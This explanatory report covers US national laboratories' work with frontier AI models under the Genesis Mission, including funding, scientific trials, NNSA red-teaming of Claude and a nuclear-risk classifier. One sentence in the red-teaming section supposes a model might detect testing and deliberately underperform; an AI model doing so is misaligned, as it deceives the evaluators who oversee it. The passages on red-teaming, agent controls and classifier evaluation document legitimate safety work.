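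For general use, Google pointed the laboratories to Gemini for Government, a secure cloud service that includes Gemini 3, then its leading public model. According to *How Google Public Sector and Google DeepMind can power the Genesis Mission* (Kelly and Douraghy, 2025), the laboratories would get it on the same terms and at the same price as every other federal agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, had agreed to that price, 47 cents per agency, in August (GSA, 2025).

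### What each side gets

The developers get feedback from experts who are hard to hire. OpenAI said that scientists' responses at the February event would help shape its future systems. Anthropic planned to use what it learned at the laboratories to build its tools. It also said that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. Anthropic did not say whether it could train models on that research, though such training might be worth far more to a developer than the scientists' opinions.

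The companies also gain standing in Washington. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic attended the December event at the White House, and OpenAI sent the administration its science policy recommendations the same day. Anthropic called the Livermore deployment a "blueprint" for other government research bodies and ended its announcement by inviting interested organizations to contact its sales team.

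Developers probably stand to gain more from sales, and they were willing to charge almost nothing at first. GSA (2025) announced in August that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, and MeriTalk reported that Anthropic soon matched the offer. Livermore's agreement came a month before these offers, so its original price must have been different. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* describes the cheap deals as an attempt to get agencies to adopt the products widely. A later GSA price list shows a 50% discount on tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure use, in place of the $1 offer for ChatGPT. An agency whose staff use ChatGPT heavily could pay much more than a dollar under that arrangement.

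The laboratories get tools that save time and, if Anthropic's plans work out, engineers to adapt those tools. They also learn how frontier models fail, which is useful if the government later wants them to test new models. For example, the biology tests that Los Alamos developed with OpenAI covered models that handle images as well as text.

The laboratories risk depending on a service that someone else can end. Livermore and Berkeley were on Axios's list of places using Claude when the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026. Even a free service can create this problem. In July 2026, Kohli and Narain promised $40 million in AI use and cloud credits for Genesis researchers, along with a year of Gemini for tens of thousands of laboratory staff. After that year, the laboratories will have to pay for Gemini or take it away from people who have come to rely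 on it.

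## What is the Genesis Mission, and what access does it give?

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. The order directs the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of computers, data and models. In July 2026 the department chose the first outside research teams to use the platform, which gives them access to frontier models that companies have agreed to supply. The order itself does not entitle the laboratories to a developer's model weights or to unreleased models.

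### Who leads it

The order, published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), divides leadership between two officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright must build the Platform and carry out the mission within the department. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary may also pick a political appointee to run the mission day to day, and that job went to Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who used to run research at IBM. Gil meets the directors of all 17 laboratories every week, according to FedScoop.

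All three men are presidential appointees, so the mission does not make the laboratories more independent of the White House.

When the mission began, McKenzie (2025) reported that the department aimed to double the productivity and influence of American research within ten years. The order calls for "dramatic acceleration" but sets no numerical target.

### What the Platform must provide

The order lists six things that the Platform must provide "to the maximum extent practicable":

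1. Powerful computers, both the laboratories' own supercomputers and secure cloud services, that can train and run large models.
2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs, evaluate the results of experiments and automate routine work.
3. Computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software that optimizes designs.
4. Foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular fields of science.
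5. Secure access to datasets, whether federal, proprietary, open or synthetic.
6. Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct, such as robotic laboratories.

This list doesn't include general-purpose models from developers. The closest item is the fourth, which covers field-specific models that the government would train on its own data. Brookhaven, for example, has been developing one for nuclear and particle physics, using 300 petabytes of data from its particle collider (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Such a model might be excellent at physics but useless at hacking or political strategy, so it would do little to balance the power of someone who controls a frontier model.

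### What the order asks of companies

Section 5(c) requires the secretary to find ways to work with outside organizations that have advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise, for example through the CRADAs that the laboratories already use for joint research. It sets no deadline.

The secretary must first write standard agreements, including "data-use and model-sharing agreements". The order doesn't define a model-sharing agreement or specify who would share with whom. A developer could use one to lend a frontier model to a laboratory, or a laboratory could use one to give a company a model trained on federal data. The rest of the section fits the second reading better, because its security rules are for outsiders who use the government's datasets, models and computers.

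The secretary must also set policies on who owns, licenses and sells intellectual property from the mission, including inventions from experiments that AI directed. If an agent built on Claude proposed a new alloy and a robotic laboratory at Argonne made it, Argonne's contractor, the department and Anthropic might all want a share of the rights. A clear policy would settle this in advance. The policies must also protect trade secrets, but only those developed under the mission, so a developer that lent its weights to a laboratory would need a separate agreement to protect them.

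The remaining duties concern security. Outside collaborators must follow uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity, and comply with laws on classified information, privacy and exports. The secretary must also ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone seeking to use the Platform. That standard will be hard to maintain because the mission is also meant to reach students, interns and hundreds of institutions.

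The order places all of these duties on officials. It does not require developers to sign an agreement or hand over a model, released or unreleased, and it gives the secretary no way to compel companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to take part. A separate order of June 2026 deals with models that have advanced cyber capabilities.

### Did the department meet its deadlines?

The dates in the table are counted from the day the president signed the order.

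| Deadline | Date | What the secretary had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges that AI might help to solve | The department published 26 on February 12; when it sent them is unclear |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available | Unclear |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | Unclear; in February Gil said teams were on track |
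| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear; the department funded four robotics testbeds in October |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | The department showed a recorded video on July 22 |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president | Unclear |

The order required the secretary to send the list of challenges to Kratsios, who then had 30 days to review and expand it. The 26 challenges appeared 20 days after the secretary's deadline, within the time allowed for that review. Slides by LLNL (2026), the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, trace the list to 134 proposals from late 2024, a year before the order. Reviewers chose 33 of them and merged those into 26.

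The next three deadlines are hard to check because the order did not require the department to publish the results. Gil gave a rough answer on computing two weeks before the deadline, when he said at Brookhaven that the gap between what scientists could use and what the laboratories had was "massive". On data, he told FedScoop in February that the teams were already using AI to attack their own systems and test the defenses (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). But much of the data was still not usable nine months later. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), Gil said that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

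Four robotics testbeds led by national laboratories will receive $30 million over three years, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). This funding could plausibly have resulted from the review, though the department did not connect the two.

The Department of Energy demonstrated the Genesis Mission platform 30 days early, at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the demonstration followed "several delays and false starts" that day, and that some audience members were disappointed to get a recording. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told them, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today," but Johney Green, director of the Savannah River laboratory, looked forward to using it "as it emerges".

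The department can fairly claim to have met this deadline, because the order only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability. But a recording is weak evidence that the Platform worked, because it only shows that the system did something once, under conditions its builders chose. A live session in which an outside team worked on one of the challenges would have been much more convincing.

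The secretary sends the annual report to the president, not to Congress, and nobody has to publish it. The report should cover the Platform's status, its users, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies. It must also include any recommendations for new "authorities" (legal powers). If the department ever wanted a right to see developers' models, the report would be an obvious place to ask for it.

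### What a user gets

In the video, a scientist signs in to the Platform through their own institution and opens the Model Access Gateway, which offers models from several suppliers. They choose a model and receive a key, a code that lets their software send requests to the model. They can then connect the model to simulation agents, laboratory datasets and other tools, or add their own tools. According to the video, there is "no waiting on procurement."

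The shared sign-in was one of the harder parts to build. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that it took several months and was an administrative problem as well as a technical one. Each institution confirms its own users' identities, so the vetting that the order demands probably depends in part on how well hundreds of separate organizations do this.

Spears said the Platform "levels the playing field" for participating institutions. It probably makes the most difference to small university teams that could not otherwise afford heavy use of a frontier model. It matters less to staff at Livermore, who already had Claude, or at Berkeley, whose CBorg portal offered a similar choice of models before the order.

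Of the four levels of access, the gateway's frontier models seem to fit commercial accounts or government cloud services. LLNL's diagram of the Platform shows some language models running in the cloud and others on the laboratories' own machines. It doesn't identify them, but the ones on laboratory machines probably have public weights or were trained by the laboratories. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026), the department promised research teams "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners". That wording suggests that the companies decide which models to offer and when.

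The only model weights the mission deals in directly are ones that anyone can download. The department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to its program page *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025). It plans to release open-weight models for scientists to share, and Argonne National Laboratory invites other organizations to contribute theirs. A laboratory can run such models without anyone's permission, as Berkeley already does. It then doesn't have to depend on the developers, but it still can't see what they haven't released.

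### Rules for agents

The Platform's agents might run simulations on a supercomputer or operate robots in a laboratory. According to FedScoop, lawmakers asked the department about the dangers of agents without limits and the risk that adversaries would reverse-engineer Genesis models.

LLNL's slides present controls proposed by a working group on Genesis agents. An agent should start with little freedom and gain more only as evidence of its reliability grows. The slides describe four levels. An agent that searches the literature or helps with code needs a record of its actions, a spending cap and a list of approved tools. One that runs a series of simulations also needs a human to review its plan and approve costly steps. For repeated workflows, teams should keep software versions fixed and test for errors after each change. An agent that controls physical equipment needs a fixed procedure,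 the fewest permissions possible, monitoring independent of the agent, and a kill switch.

The group also recommends that every serious run produce an "Agent Run Record" listing the model and prompts, the agent's plans, every tool it used, its errors, and each point where a human stepped in. It is unclear how many of the group's recommendations the department has adopted. If the department kept such records across hundreds of projects, it would have unusually good evidence of how frontier models behave during long tasks. That evidence would cover only released models, but it would help the laboratories develop the expertise they'd need to test unreleased ones.

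### More agencies, including defense

The Genesis Mission began as a Department of Energy program and became a government-wide one on July 22, 2026. In *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026), Kratsios announced that more than 15 agencies would contribute, including NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Department.

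Many of the new challenges are civilian, such as finding the causes of childhood cancer and making buildings last longer, but others are about weapons. The Defense Department and the NNSA plan to use agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The NNSA will also use AI to qualify new materials for the nuclear arsenal and to trace the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source.

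The Defense Department is also a large funder, on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop. If all of that counts toward the $5 billion, defense supplies about 30% of it. This makes it harder to treat the Platform as belonging only to civilian scientists. Argonne may remain a civilian laboratory, but it would share the Platform with weapons designers and with an agency whose budget is far bigger than its own.

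### The consortium

The Genesis Mission Consortium is the main way for companies and universities to join the Genesis Mission. The department announced the consortium on February 9, 2026, less than two months after signing memoranda with 24 organizations. TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the nonprofit RTI International, runs it for the department. Members join working groups on subjects such as robotics and cloud computing, and attend meetings where they might find partners.

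The consortium had about 40 members in July and around 70 by November, according to Wilkinson. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than 340 members, but that is also the number of institutions that took part in the first research awards. Many of those are universities that never joined the consortium.

The mission has a foreign partner as well. Japan became the first one through a $1 billion partnership, according to the Department of Energy.

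### The money that Congress provided

Officials and companies have announced large sums for Genesis, but the amounts differ in kind and partly overlap, so adding them would give a misleading total.

| Announced | Amount | Who provides it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than $320 million | Department of Energy | Appropriated money |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Department of Energy | Appropriated money for research awards |
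| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | More than 15 agencies | Research awards, funding calls, datasets and use of facilities |
| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Consortium members | Partner support |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 companies | AI tools and computing credits |

The first $320 million came from the 2025 tax and spending law and other appropriations, according to *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (Department of Energy, 2025). It paid for the first work on the Platform. Appropriations are funds approved by Congress, which the department can spend on salaries, equipment or anything else the law allows. Argonne received $30 million to lead a group that builds scientific models, and four laboratories shared $40 million for a project called the American Science Cloud (Zhang, 2025).

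In March 2026, the department invited research teams to compete for $293 million. Small Phase I teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, while larger Phase II teams could win $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department received more than 5,000 proposals, the most in its history, according to *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (EconoTimes, 2026).

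In July the department chose 278 teams, most of them small. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Although companies lead few teams, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than the 142 universities. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives one reason, which is that the larger teams had to include a private partner.

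The largest award is $60 million over three years, four times the maximum the department stated in March. It goes to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve the time needed to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026).

In October the department added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million, and six Phase I awards. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) gives the total as 297 projects, although the earlier 278 and these 18 add up to 296. FedScoop reported in July that the department had already allocated $250 million of the $293 million fund. The October awards would bring that to $409 million, which is more than the fund. The department may have enlarged the fund, or the totals may include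 money for later years that Congress has not yet approved. The department plans another funding call in fiscal year 2027, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (Department of Energy, 2026).

The $5 billion from other agencies is less firm. Part of it is datasets and research facilities that the government already has, and the Defense Department's larger contribution is for a year whose budget Congress has not finished.

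Gil declined to tell FedScoop in February what the whole mission would cost. By November he had said openly that it didn't have enough money. Both chambers of Congress had turned down the request for a $1.2 billion office for AI and quantum computing. A Senate committee's draft instead allows about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress hasn't agreed on a budget, so the department is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

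### The credits that companies pledged

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies would give the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研*, 2026). That leaves about $400 million from the other six companies. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD account for over 60% of the total, and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for about a fifth.

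A credit is prepaid use of a company's own service. A laboratory can't pay salaries with credits or spend OpenAI's credits on Claude. The company also sets the price of the service, so a pledge of $200 million might cost it much less. But if a company has more paying customers than it can serve, free use for scientists displaces sales. Phoenix noted that cloud computing was scarce and expensive at the time, and that it was unclear how companies would reserve the promised capacity for researchers.

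Some of the pledges also support work outside the laboratories. Nvidia has pledged $1 billion over five years (Constantin, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, 2026), an average of $200 million a year. The money will go mainly to university research, investments in quantum computing, and cloud companies that serve the government, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian (财联社, *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”，深度参与“创世纪计划”*, 2026). Of the $60 million Microsoft pledged earlier, $40 million is cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years and $20 million is engineering and other support, according to Burt.

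The October total probably includes much of the $800 million the department announced in July. The two announcements add up to $3.2 billion, but in November Wilkinson put the companies' combined commitments at $2.5 billion.

The pledges let the laboratories use frontier models more at no immediate cost. But receiving credits doesn't guarantee access to any particular model, and the announcements did not include a promise of early access, so a scientist could spend a million dollars' worth of OpenAI credits entirely on models that other customers can also buy.

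### New supercomputers

The department is also working with chip companies to build computers at the laboratories, which could matter more in the long run. In October 2025, a month before the order, it announced two new machines at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox 10,000. Cailian describes the Argonne project as the department's largest supercomputer for research. At Oak Ridge, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to supply Lux, an AI machine due in early 2026, and Discovery, a general-purpose supercomputer due in 2028.

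A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on the scale of 2025's largest models, would take Venado about three years. A Blackwell chip can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would do 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the same run in about 13 days.

The government would then own or share a machine that could train a model of that size, but it would still need the staff, data and methods that the developers have, and the developers have advanced since 2025. Thousands of scientists will also want time on Solstice for other work. Still, a laboratory with such a machine could run many copies of a hosted model, which would narrow one of the gaps between holding a model's weights and having its developer's capabilities.

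A developer worried about a competitor seeing its model's weights would want to know who controls the machines before handing the weights over. When the department announced the Oak Ridge deal, an official said that the companies would supply the computers and much of the capital, the department would house them, and both sides would share the computing power. Gil has spoken of "new, novel partnership models" that bring in equipment at "record speeds". In return for that speed, the department may be giving a company a say in how the machine is used.

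The budget for the AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge is also uncertain, because it was part of the $1.2 billion that Congress turned down.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Some reports have accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). He has also argued that the mission serves the existing sciences. "AI is a tool," he said at Brookhaven in February, and the aim was "to do better science". He told FedScoop that the department was not ordering physicists to treat AI as the most important thing in the world. He says Congress should provide more money to address the shortage.

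The department's funding call helps explain the complaint, because existing research offices sponsor the Genesis topics. LLNL's slides link seven of the 21 topics to Basic Energy Sciences, for example, and three to High Energy Physics. If such an office pays for Genesis awards out of a budget that has not grown, it has less left for its other grants. Physicists may still get the money, but they have to do a different kind of project. According to the slides, adding AI to an existing research plan won't win an award, and applicants must show that AI could do something that traditional methods can't.

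Both sides could therefore be right about the same grant. Gil counts a grant for AI-assisted particle physics as a physics grant, while a physicist whose best idea does not need AI sees it as money that has gone elsewhere. Settling the matter would require comparing each office's spending on grants outside Genesis before and after the order.

The wider research community wants Genesis to grow, but not at the expense of basic science. In September 2026 the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists and engineers in universities, industry and the laboratories, asked the administration for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal year 2028. Its top priority was more money for research in the physical sciences and other core fields. It proposed an extra $400 million for foundational research and an extra $600 million for national missions, including Genesis,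 quantum technology and fusion. The coalition did not accuse anyone of diverting funds, but the president's request for 2027 would have cut the Office of Science while creating the new office for AI and quantum computing. That request gave scientists a good reason to worry that someone would move money between programs, even if Gil has not.

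## What have the laboratories shown they can do with frontier models?

Laboratory scientists have shown that frontier models save them time on some tasks. The NNSA has also helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, which the company would have struggled to check alone. The public evidence for both is thin, because most of the scientific results are researchers' ratings of their own experience and the main figures for the filter come from a test on a few hundred invented prompts. Almost all the work used commercially available models.

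### What scientists thought of the models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Some Los Alamos staff were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan that day, and the news took over their agenda. They knew OpenAI's earlier models but had "no clear sense of the power of the new reasoning capabilities", as Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*. Jason Pruet, the lead author, directed the laboratory's AI office. He and his colleagues learned about the model at the same time as the public, less than five months before OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado.

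The group quickly set up a trial in which almost twenty researchers had five and a half days to try o1-preview on 16 problems they chose from their own fields, such as fusion design and power grids. Nearly all said it made them significantly more productive. Most compared it to a master's or PhD student, but they generally found its ideas only modestly novel.

In one project, on the geometry of color perception, the model made a sign error and needed a lot of guidance, but the researcher estimated that it had cut two weeks of work to two days. The only baseline was the researcher's own sense of how long the work would normally take. Another researcher asked for a way to stabilize an unpredictable system, and o1-preview made critical errors that it never managed to fix. Pruet and colleagues warned that the trial was not "rigorous or statistically defensible".

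Argonne asked more people similar questions. On November 1, 2024, its researchers held 180 conversations with o1-preview about problems they had brought, then rated the experience. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% thought such models improved productivity noticeably or significantly, and half rated the solutions strong or exceptional. Only 21% found the solutions notably novel or groundbreaking. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to spend a day with a new tool may like it more than their colleagues would.

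Cappello and colleagues also tried a less subjective measure. They counted how many prompts a model needed to reach the key idea in a problem whose answer the expert already knew. The problem was how to save a model's progress during training without slowing training. GPT-4o needed five prompts, while o1-preview, with some science-oriented instructions added, needed one. The method is slow; two researchers spent five or six hours comparing models on a single task.

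### The AI Jam Session

On February 28, 2025, the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session repeated this kind of trial at nine laboratories at once, including the weapons laboratories Livermore and Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) reports that nearly 50 people from Sandia took part at Los Alamos. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says participants recorded the inputs, the outputs and their own analysis.

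OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts, or roughly five prompts per question. Brookhaven put the attendance at more than 1,600. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

Participants used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and versions of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, all of which were already available to the public. OpenAI had launched o3-mini the month before, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

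Brookhaven was unusually open about the failures. *It's Time to Jam*, by Plata and Yazak, describes several of the projects that Brookhaven's roughly 120 participants tried. Paul Baity asked for code to simulate quasiparticles, which are disturbances in a material that behave like particles. The model wrote the first files quickly, but it gave the particle the wrong spin and could not identify which other files needed to change. Baity had a working program by the end of the day, but thought that for moderately complex code, instructing the model probably takes as long as doing the work. Kuan-Chieh Hsu wanted new solutions to a computing problem and didn't get them, though the model was very good at collecting and summarizing information. Chuntian Cao got reasonable answers about how water scatters X-rays, but the model did not solve the project's central open problem.

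Scientists at Pacific Northwest were more enthusiastic. Nancy Washton, a chemist there, claimed to get five times as much done with AI, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025). Both impressions could be accurate, since the scientists chose their own problems and some were much harder than others. Neither laboratory reported timing the work.

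The event benefited the developers, who got thousands of expert problems, often with notes on where the models went wrong, in return for a day's access to models already on sale. Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), they could use the reviewed records for research, evaluation and training. The laboratories and developers could not share the records with outsiders.

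The rules also gave developers a say in what was made public. Developers could flag items for removal from the records, and they reviewed publications that drew on those records. No outside publication could link a result to a named model unless every participating developer agreed. These terms are reasonable for joint research but would be a serious weakness in a safety test, because a developer could stop the testers from saying publicly that its model had failed.

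Pacific Northwest said it would share the findings in a follow-up report, which does not seem to have appeared. The laboratories' largest trial of frontier models has therefore produced attendance figures and anecdotes, but no public measure of how often the models were right.

### An agent at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source at Lawrence Berkeley is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has more than 230,000 variables, and any interruption to the beam typically means losing at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent the team built to help run the accelerator. The agent turns a request in plain English into a plan, finds the right variables and writes the code. Once an operator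 approves, it runs the experiment.

Hellert and colleagues tested the agent on a task too rare to have standard software. It had to move the accelerator's adjustable magnets through their full range and back while measuring the beam, to see whether the beam's size depended on the direction the magnets moved. They estimate that preparing this by hand would typically take several hours of scripting. The agent did it in a few minutes, which they describe as about a hundredfold gain.

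That figure covers only the preparation. The measurement still took about an hour, so if preparing by hand takes four hours, the whole job went from about five hours to a little over one. That is still a large saving, but it comes from a single task, and the baseline is an estimate rather than a timed attempt by a person. As the team expected, the experiment showed that direction made no difference.

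The agent could use a model running inside the control-room network, or reach ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through CBorg, Berkeley's portal. Another accelerator could do the same with an ordinary business account, and the team has published its code. The laboratory added three things that a general-purpose model does not come with: an organized map of the variables, limits on what the agent could touch, and a requirement that a human approve every change to the machine.

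### A fusion exam for 22 models

Los Alamos has published the most careful test of scientific ability. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or another energy source crushes a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it ignites. A team from the laboratory and Nvidia wrote the questions, and two fusion researchers checked each question and answer.

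The team asked each of 22 models the questions three times, without internet access. Software checked the numbers and the algebra. Three models then graded each answer out of 100, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. If at least two of them found a critical physics error, such as a wrong equation, the answer could score no more than 40.

| Model | Public weights? | Overall | Numerical questions | Qualitative questions |
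|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 69.2 | 58.9 | 71.2 |
| Inkling Small | Yes | 65.9 | 53.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 63.2 | 55.3 | 63.1 |
| Nemotron Ultra | Yes | 58.3 | 48.5 | 59.2 |
| Prospero, the team's own model | Not stated | About 40 | 23.2 | 51.7 |
| The model Prospero started from | Yes | About 30 | 18.8 | 32.3 |

Calculations were the hardest type of question for every model. Depending on the model, the graders found critical errors in 58% to 71% of the numerical answers. At that rate, a physicist would have to check every calculation, which would use up some of the time the model saves.

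No human took the exam, so the scores cannot show how the models compare with a fusion scientist. Two of the three graders, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also being graded, although all three agreed on the top three models. Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, so a stronger public model might have done better.

Prospero is a weapons laboratory's attempt to build its own specialist model. The team trained an open-weight model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on about a million sample questions, which raised its score on fusion by 10.7 points. It still finished almost 29 points behind Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model that anybody could buy. Prospero started from a much weaker model, so this isn't a fair test of specialized training, but it does support Pruet's view that a laboratory needs the companies' models.

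Radha and colleagues also tested whether searching the scientific literature would improve the models' scores. It added about 14 points for Gemma 4, a smaller model, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4, perhaps because GPT-5.4 had already learned much of what the search turned up. They think special training is more likely to matter in fields with proprietary data. Much of weapons science would fit that description.

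The study also supports hosting on practical grounds, because limits on how much text the closed models could handle got in the way of long problems with many steps. A laboratory that runs open weights on its own machines can set those limits itself, and a hosted copy of a closed model might give it similar control.

### Results and promises

Much of what the laboratories and developers have published about their joint work describes activity rather than results. OpenAI's December 2025 summary lists the jam, the model on Venado and the work on biology, but doesn't report their results. When Los Alamos announced that o3 was in service, OpenAI's Kevin Weil predicted that in science, "what once took years could happen in months".

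*Advances In AI for Science* (2026), a set of slides from the U.S. Department of Energy, describes a laboratory project that promises a speedup of more than 100 times in the search for magnetic materials. The slides don't explain the old search in enough detail to interpret that figure. Pacific Northwest used Claude to imitate attacks on a computer network so that defenders could fix a weakness and then quickly rerun the same attack. Anthropic called this a proof of concept, which seems fair.

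The Genesis awards are too recent to count as evidence. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 of the projects, but the department chose them only in July 2026.

Scientists may have done important work with o3 on Venado that they cannot publish. If so, outsiders cannot judge the only known case of a laboratory hosting a developer's closed model. The published studies all used commercial accounts or open-weight models, so they provide good evidence that access helps but little evidence on whether hosting does.

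### Why a nuclear answer needs a cleared expert

Someone grading a model's answer about nuclear weapons has to know the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified. A developer's own staff could not tell whether a confident, detailed reply was a real step toward a bomb or plausible nonsense. An unclassified answer key would reveal the information the test is meant to protect, and even the choice of questions could hint at which steps experts consider difficult. The model's answer might also be classified, because US law treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

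The NNSA and the weapons laboratories employ most of the people who can do this grading. A university or private evaluator could not easily replace them, so testing models for nuclear risks is the laboratories' strongest claim to special access.

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers out of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Anthropic had released the model to the public a month before the testing began, so the NNSA could have discovered that the release was dangerous but could not have prevented it.

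In its later account of the partnership, Anthropic does not say how many questions the testers asked or how often Claude gave a worrying answer. The work shows that the NNSA could run a developer's model in a secret setting and keep testing it for a year, but not how dangerous the model was.

A reassuring result would have limits too. Testers can try only the approaches they think of, and an attacker with more time might find another. The result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools, and it can become outdated when the developer releases the next version. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Even if a model gives a correct answer, building a weapon still takes rare materials and an industrial effort. Because the evidence is secret, outsiders have to trust the testers' conclusion.

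### How the nuclear classifier works

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the laboratories. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one looks for conversations in which somebody may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. Its makers built and tested it in five steps:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in a secure environment.
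2. They drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Using examples from the NNSA, Anthropic generated a set of harmful and harmless test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results.
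5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made improvements and repeated the cycle.

The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA. The indicators let Anthropic use what the NNSA had learned without seeing the secrets behind it, and the invented prompts let the NNSA check the classifier without reading users' conversations. Other agencies could copy this method for other dangerous subjects, and it may be the most useful result of the partnership.

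The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which is possible only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. In a set of 300, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones.

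The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, which is encouraging but not conclusive. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. Even a much lower rate would cause problems in practice, because very few people who talk to Claude want to build a bomb. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 1%, then in a million conversations the classifier would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

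The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic's second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

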